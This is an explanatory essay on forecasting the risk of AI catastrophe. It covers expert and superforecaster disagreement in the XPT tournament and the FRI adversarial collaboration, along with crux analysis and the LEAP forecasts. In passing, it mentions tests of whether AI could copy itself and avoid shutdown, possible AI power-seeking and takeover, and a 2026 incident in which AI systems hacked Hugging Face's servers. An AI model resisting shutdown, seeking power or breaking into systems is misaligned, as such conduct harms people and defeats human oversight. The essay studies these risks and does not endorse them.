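A forecaster who finds a single number too precise can give a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used ranges instead of single values for the steps to an AI catastrophe. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%. He stressed that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that an average can hide this.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly easy to control and the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control and the risk is 40%. The risk is probably 1%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 4.9%, because the hard-to-control case contributes 4 percentage points. Someone deciding today whether to buy insurance should use the 4.9%. The split still matters because research showing which case is true would be very valuable.

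The two summaries also help explain why forecasters give such different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that standard scoring rules reward a forecaster with a range of beliefs for reporting the average, here 4.9%, even if she considers the middle value, 1%, her real belief.

The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. A commenter on the forum version of Bates's essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, thought Bates was much too confident in choosing the geometric mean, which for two estimates is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 10% and 0.1% is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. If you think each estimate has an even chance of being right, your overall probability should be about 5%. The geometric mean may be reasonable for combining several people's opinions, but it shouldn't replace the ordinary average in this case.

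All these methods produce a single number. Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities say that when the evidence is poor, a person can reasonably hold a range, such as 1% to 10%, without treating any value in it as more likely than another. Such a range describes many people's beliefs about AI more accurately than "4.9%" does, though it also makes some decisions harder.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that two policies, safety testing and a long pause in AI development, would each halve its probability. Testing costs half a unit, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. The pause costs 25 units, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. Someone who puts the risk between 1% and 10% should support testing, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that. But they would need a more precise estimate to decide about the pause, because 5% falls within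 their range.

People who use a range of probabilities need another rule to make a decision. They could plan for the top of the range, but that means acting as if the risk were exactly 10%, and anyone could change the decision by adding a far-fetched worst case. They could choose the middle, which brings back a single number. Or they could do nothing until the evidence improves, which assumes without argument that inaction is the safe choice.

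Refusing to choose a single probability has another drawback, which the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. The first bet loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if you give the event a probability range of 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Many rules for imprecise probabilities would then allow you to turn down both, even if you knew from the start that you would be offered the second.

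## Experiments on disagreement about extinction risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments to see whether debate changes forecasters' minds about extinction risk, since they can't wait for the outcome to settle their disagreements. In the first, the XPT, it offered money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. In the second, it brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views about AI for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed.

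### What the tournament's participants predicted

The table shows median forecasts for 2100 from the end of the XPT. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its comments, but the forecasts of AI catastrophe come from Hadshar. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten.

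| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In the first two rows, "experts" means all the tournament's experts, and in the others it means specialists in AI or nuclear war. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the ratios between their extinction forecasts were similar for the two risks. AI specialists' forecast for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear specialists' forecast for nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters'.

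Both kinds of specialist may know something that superforecasters don't. But the similar ratios suggest that much of the difference between the AI specialists' estimate and the superforecasters' comes from something other than knowledge of AI. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. In Tetlock's 1997 survey, the nuclear specialists gave lower chances of nuclear use than the generalists did, so people who study a danger don't always rate it as more likely.

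The way participants were recruited is probably part of the explanation. People applied to take part, and two analysts then decided which applicants counted as experts, based on their publications and work history. According to a passage a reader quoted from the full study, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement consider existential risk a top priority. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI specialists in general would have said.

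### Why paid debate changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. When it contacted some of them again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

Several participants have described the debate as thin. They exchanged written comments, often with people they knew only by username. One recalled that replies usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

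Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the tournament's 59 questions ranged too widely. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Astral Codex Ten also quotes him as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. If the other participants lacked that expertise too, the XPT hardly tested whether technical experts can persuade generalists.

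McCluskey thought many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. One of them doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, but became less sure of this after McCluskey pointed him to work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But doubts about progress explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the AI experts' forecast without that assumption.

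The tournament's results led Alexander, an outsider, to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%. He had no good objection to the tournament's incentives or to the forecasters' intelligence, but he found it hard to defer to the forecasters because he thought their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, were bad.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute's next experiment, held in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. All forecasts in the table are medians.

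| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts |
| Time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

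The concerned group's estimate of extinction risk fell by five points, though persuasion by the sceptics was not the main reason. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not measure how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. It found the concerned group through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Two of the sceptics were also domain experts. The experiment therefore compares worried people with unworried people, and the two groups may have differed in many ways besides technical training.

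The definition of existential catastrophe also made the gap look larger. It required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left many people alive in a booming economy would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. When the team asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%. The gap was still large, but it shrank from a factor of about 170 to a factor of 32.

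The gap doesn't seem to be due to misunderstanding or to sceptics not taking the subject seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as the other group.

### How to find and rank a crux

The participants looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. To judge a possible crux, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the event is and how high she would put the risk if it happened. Together with her present estimate of the risk, those two numbers determine what her estimate should be if the event doesn't happen, because her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by probability.

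Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and gives some event a 30% chance. If the event would raise her estimate to 30%, then her estimate without it, r, must satisfy

20% = 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × r

which makes r about 16%. She has a 30% chance of moving up by ten points and a 70% chance of moving down by about four, so on average the answer will move her by six points.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses "value of information" to mean how much the answer to a question would change one person's view. Its notes on its data give the example of an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts extinction risk at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people, but her estimate of extinction risk would be 3% whether or not it happened. The question therefore has a value of zero for her, however important the attack would be.

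A question can also have a low value because the event is very unlikely. One of the project's best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they expected to learn little from the question because they gave the finding only about a 1% chance.

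A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much learning an answer would narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. Ana gives an event a 30% chance and would raise her risk estimate to 30% if it happened. Ben gives the event a 10% chance and would raise his estimate to 4%. If the event happens, the gap grows from 19 points to 26, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 15. An observer who gives the event a 20% chance, halfway between Ana's and Ben's forecasts, should expect a gap of about 17 points.

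If Ana and Ben had both given the event a 20% chance, the average gap would have stayed at 19 points. A question is therefore likely to narrow a disagreement only if people expect different answers to it. This makes it less likely that the next few years will settle the argument, because XPT participants who were very worried about AI and those who were not made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts.

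### How much the cruxes explained

The METR question was the best crux for reducing disagreement between the two sides. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

Some questions did better at informing one side. For at least half the people in each group, the project found a question whose answer would be 5–10% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The institute gives two examples, both involving an event with a 20% chance. A concerned person who put the risk of catastrophe at 25% would lower that estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who put the risk at 1% would raise it to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't.

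The 5% figure applies to a single question, and the answers to dozens of other questions will be known by 2030. Together they could close more of the gap, but nobody can calculate their combined effect because the team didn't ask how the answers were related. For example, a finding that AI seeks power would make several of the other warning signs more likely. The team also points out that any question expected to remove most of the disagreement would be odd, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

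Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were poor cruxes. The concerned group cared more about research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Technical experts' forecasting skill has been tested best on benchmark scores, which are mostly not the results that either group said would change its mind about extinction.

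Some of the demonstrations the sceptics were waiting for may have begun to appear. In 2026, AI systems hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harford (2026) calls the event unsettling in *The problem with P(doom)*. The hack doesn't by itself answer the METR question, because breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI could survive attempts to shut it down. It would still be worth asking the 11 sceptics for new estimates, since they said demonstrations would persuade them where theory hadn't.

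Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that surprising news had come out, though loyalty to a group could have the same effect.

Technical experts may be more useful for finding forecasting questions than for answering them. In a related project, the institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and used the interviews to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. The average question in this set that resolves in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

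### Disagreement about the long run

Neither misunderstanding nor short-term expectations explained most of the gap, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked at longer-term expectations. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to surpass people at everything, partly because physical work would stay hard and some tasks would still need a person. They also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. Technical research can help estimate how often AI systems would develop such goals, but it is much less informative about how difficult killing everyone would be or how society would respond.

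The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a period of 1,000 years, with medians of 40% and 30% for severe harm. But this question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. It counted the loss of half the population or a severe fall in people's well-being, as well as extinction. The published medians don't separate the effects of these two changes, so they don't show whether the groups disagree only about timing. The 405-year difference in when they expect AI to displace humanity is some evidence that they do.

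These differences reflected more general ones, including the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. No experiment has yet shown whether people who trust such arguments make better forecasts.

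Many sceptics still considered the risk worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 can therefore support the same policy, though agreement gets harder as the policy gets more expensive.

### Are accurate forecasters less worried?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This result seemed to favour low estimates.

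This could have happened even if good judgment were unrelated to low risk estimates. Superforecasters, about half of the participants, gave lower estimates, and they scored better at predicting others' forecasts only because they were better at predicting each other's.

By 2025 the institute could compare participants' views on risk with their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a better test than the 2023 one because it uses what happened instead of what other people said. The new result removes most of the support that the 2023 result gave to low estimates, but it does not support high ones.

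The missing correlation might also reflect a noisy measure of skill. When luck affects people's scores, the correlation we observe is roughly

true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.3, we would observe a correlation of only 0.15. Even with usable scores from all 169 participants, a correlation that small would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, may have measured skill this poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that short-run accuracy is limited evidence so far about whose long-run estimates to believe. The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a fairer comparison.

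### The case for trusting superforecasters

Some decisions depend on which group is right. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether speeding up science would do more good than harm if it also helped terrorists engineer viruses. He calculated that the annual extinction risk from such technology implied by the XPT experts' forecasts was 140 times as high as that implied by the superforecasters'. Under the experts' forecasts, one version of his model implied that faster science would be a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold was far higher under the superforecasters' forecasts.

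Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He calls the XPT's forecasts the "gold standard" because they come from many people with good forecasting records, who had contact with relevant experts and were paid to do well. Few of the experts had a forecasting record, so that part of his argument applies mainly to the superforecasters. He thinks anyone who prefers other numbers has to explain why.

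Later results have weakened that point. Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and they were less accurate on AI. Contact with experts may have helped less than Clancy hoped, since many experts left and people were slow to reply to each other. Both biology specialists and superforecasters underestimated how much language models could help someone make a pathogen, which is directly relevant to Clancy's question. Paying forecasters for accuracy also isn't practical for forecasts that extend to 2100.

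The superforecasters still have one clear advantage, because nobody chose them for their interest in catastrophe. Experts who have spent years on a danger have probably met few colleagues who think it negligible, and may have entered the field because of an early worry that was never tested against later evidence. Superforecasters are also used to events that sound alarming and then don't happen. They can fairly ask why experts on AI and on nuclear war, who know quite different things, both gave risk estimates seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters' own.

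### The case for trusting the experts

The strongest evidence in the experts' favor is that they were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. Alexander found another early example in a leaked figure of $63 million for the cost of training GPT-4. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million. He also compared forecasts of when AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The superforecasters said 2060 and the experts said 2045, but he thought GPT-4 was already close.

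Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions that usually had precedents, but extinction caused by AI has no precedent. Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing dozens of other questions. If so, the low estimates may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments.

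Some skilled forecasters outside the XPT also give high estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put the chance of AI taking over by 2100 at 25% if no other catastrophe came first. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed Samotsvety and Peter Wildeford among strong forecasters who gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The list is short, and the reader acknowledged that such forecasters belong to the same community.

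Superforecasters have also been moving towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by more than experts had. If superforecasters are coming to expect what experts already expected, the experts deserve some credit.

An expert's success in forecasting benchmarks is mostly evidence that they can predict the speed of AI progress, which was not the main source of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Both sides agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of extinction risk differed by more than a factor of 100.

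### What a broader panel expects

LEAP's members are a more varied group of experts than the XPT's. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they forecast the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That threshold is more than 800 million people, but it is far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts.

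| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts, without assuming either scenario, gave a catastrophe of this size a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts had given it a 12% chance by 2100. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even assuming rapid AI progress, although AI had advanced faster over those four years than almost anyone expected. The most likely reason is that the two projects recruited different people. Expert estimates of AI risk may depend more on which experts a project recruits than on how AI has advanced.

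The institute's summary gives these catastrophe medians only for the experts, but it also gives the superforecasters' median for a smaller kind of disaster. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters don't seem to think AI is harmless. People in both camps expected faster progress to leave society less time to adapt, and some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

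Researchers will also be able to score forecasts of the smaller disasters. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which several AI models forecast losses ranging from £1 billion or 1,000 lives to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI causing the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. He thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are unconvinced by any estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* maintains that the extinction estimates of 2026 are no more rigorous than those of 2024. A good record of forecasting billion-pound losses would answer part of that objection, but forecasters would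 still have to show that whatever makes small AI disasters common also makes the largest ones likely.
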